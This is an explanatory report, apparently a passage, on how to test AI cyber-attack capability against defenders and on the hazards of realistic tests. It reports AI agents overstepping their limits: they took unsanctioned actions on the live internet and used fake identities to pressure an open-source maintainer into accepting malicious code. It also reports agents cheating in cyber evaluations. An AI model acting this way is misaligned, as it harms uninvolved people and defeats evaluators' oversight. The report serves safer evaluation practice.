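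So evaluators will have to use human teams sparingly. They can save them for models that have already beaten every other opponent. AI defenders can handle most of the remaining runs, with a few human runs to check whether the AI defenders are competent.

Cutting the agent's computing budget would be a bad way to save money. AISI found that raising the usual limits on agents' computation changes their measured capability. A model that fails because it ran out of computation may look safer than it is.

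Several of the rules take almost no effort to follow. A developer that can't afford a defender can still report that there wasn't one. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The reporting rules seem reasonable for everyone, and the more expensive testing rules mainly for developers that want to make claims about strong opposition.

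### Comparing results when defenders change

Evaluators will need to update their defenders, or the tests will become too easy. But then a new model's score is no longer comparable with an old one's. Suppose they get these results:

| | Defender from 2026 | Defender from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's success rate | 40% | not tested |
| Newer model's success rate | 70% | 40% |

If evaluators replaced the defender without testing any model against both the old and new ones, they would have only the two 40 percent results and might conclude that nothing had changed. Testing the newer model against both defenders shows that it is a much better attacker and that the defender has improved too.

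By the Elo formula, the newer model is about 218 points stronger than the older one, and the older model should succeed against the new defender about 16 percent of the time. This prediction is worth checking, because attacks on networks may not fit the formula well. The new defender might have fixed the one weakness that the older model relied on, and the older model's success rate would then be close to zero.

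To use this method, evaluators have to store old defenders and keep their software working, which may get harder over the years. Ideally, they would also keep access to old models. But one stored defender and one current defender would be enough for most purposes.

### When the defender breaks down

AI defenders can also fail for reasons unrelated to the attacker. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments, one defender locked itself out of its own machine. Failures like this can make an average very misleading.

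Suppose an agent succeeds 10 percent of the time when the defender works and 90 percent of the time when the defender has crashed. If the defender crashes in three runs out of ten, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 34 percent. Someone who read only this figure might think a working defender is much weaker than it is.

It is better to report all three figures than to leave out the runs in which the defender crashed, because real defenders also break down and the attacker may have caused the crash. Before the test, the evaluator can also try the defender against a simple, known attack that any competent defender should stop. The evaluator should decide in advance what to do if the defender fails this check. Otherwise, they may be tempted to replace only the defenders that produced inconvenient results.

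The defender's record should include what it did to the network, such as disconnecting servers, as well as whether it stopped the attack.

Attackers can also succeed by cheating, without beating the defender. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of successful runs before counting them as wins over the defender.

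### What can stay secret

Developers may object that describing their tests would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, and suggest that developers instead give these to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would then provide a statement for the public report. The same arrangement could work for defenders, whose detection rules and known weaknesses should stay private. Keeping test networks private also makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training.

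An evaluator can describe the strength of the opposition without revealing technical details that would help a criminal. For example, the evaluator can report that nobody responded to alerts, or that three professionals defended the network with full access and no warning. Readers need these facts more than they need the technical details.

Governments are becoming more secretive in some areas. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the standards for the US government's voluntary cyber tests are classified. *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns*, from the news site Catenaa, reports that a directive has also moved the results of federal model tests from public reports to internal government channels. Officials said some findings could expose sensitive information about advanced AI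 systems.

That may be a good reason to withhold particular findings. But if the standards and the results are both secret, the public can't tell whether a model that "passed" had faced a security team or an empty network. A short public statement of what opposition the model faced would fix much of this at little risk.

### The hazards of realistic tests

The most serious objection is that realistic tests can harm people outside them. In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence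 of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent, which also left messages and materials online that later agents found and used.

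AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's. It had not told the agents to avoid involving outsiders. Its security team noticed the activity through general monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

The task's difficulty probably contributed too. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and less acceptable methods, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

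This finding complicates the case for stronger opponents. The best available defender may make a task impossible, and an agent that can't get past the security team may start looking for people outside the test who are easier to fool. The people who stopped the agent in July were in effect active defenders, but they hadn't agreed to take part.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing. It tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. In its earlier incident report, AISI had also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route and to grant internet access only for a specific reason.

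Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, gave similar advice later that month in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI, and its advice covers ordinary language-model agents. It recommends telling agents exactly what the task includes and forbids, limiting the network addresses they can reach, and being able to stop them quickly. It also advises evaluators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The practices are voluntary, but Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the most detailed federal guidance on securing AI test environments.

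Most of these precautions still allow strong opponents. Paid defenders can work inside a closed range, and actors or other AI models can play the employees whom an attacker might try to deceive. Some precautions also make the results more reliable. For example, the three agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which would help prevent an attacker from reading the defender's passwords.

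An AI defender that controls a whole network is also a potential hazard, so the evaluator should monitor and restrict it in the same way as the attacker.

Safety precautions make tests somewhat less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up a new technique or download a tool the evaluators didn't anticipate, so it may do worse than a real attacker would. Local copies of common tools would reduce this handicap but not remove it. An agent told that it may give up might be less likely to break the rules, but it might also abandon attacks that would have worked. Evaluators should accept these handicaps when avoiding them would endanger people who never agreed to be part of a test, and should list the handicaps in the report beside the strength of the defenders.

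Newer models are unlikely to remove the need for such precautions. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this general kind, this time in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.
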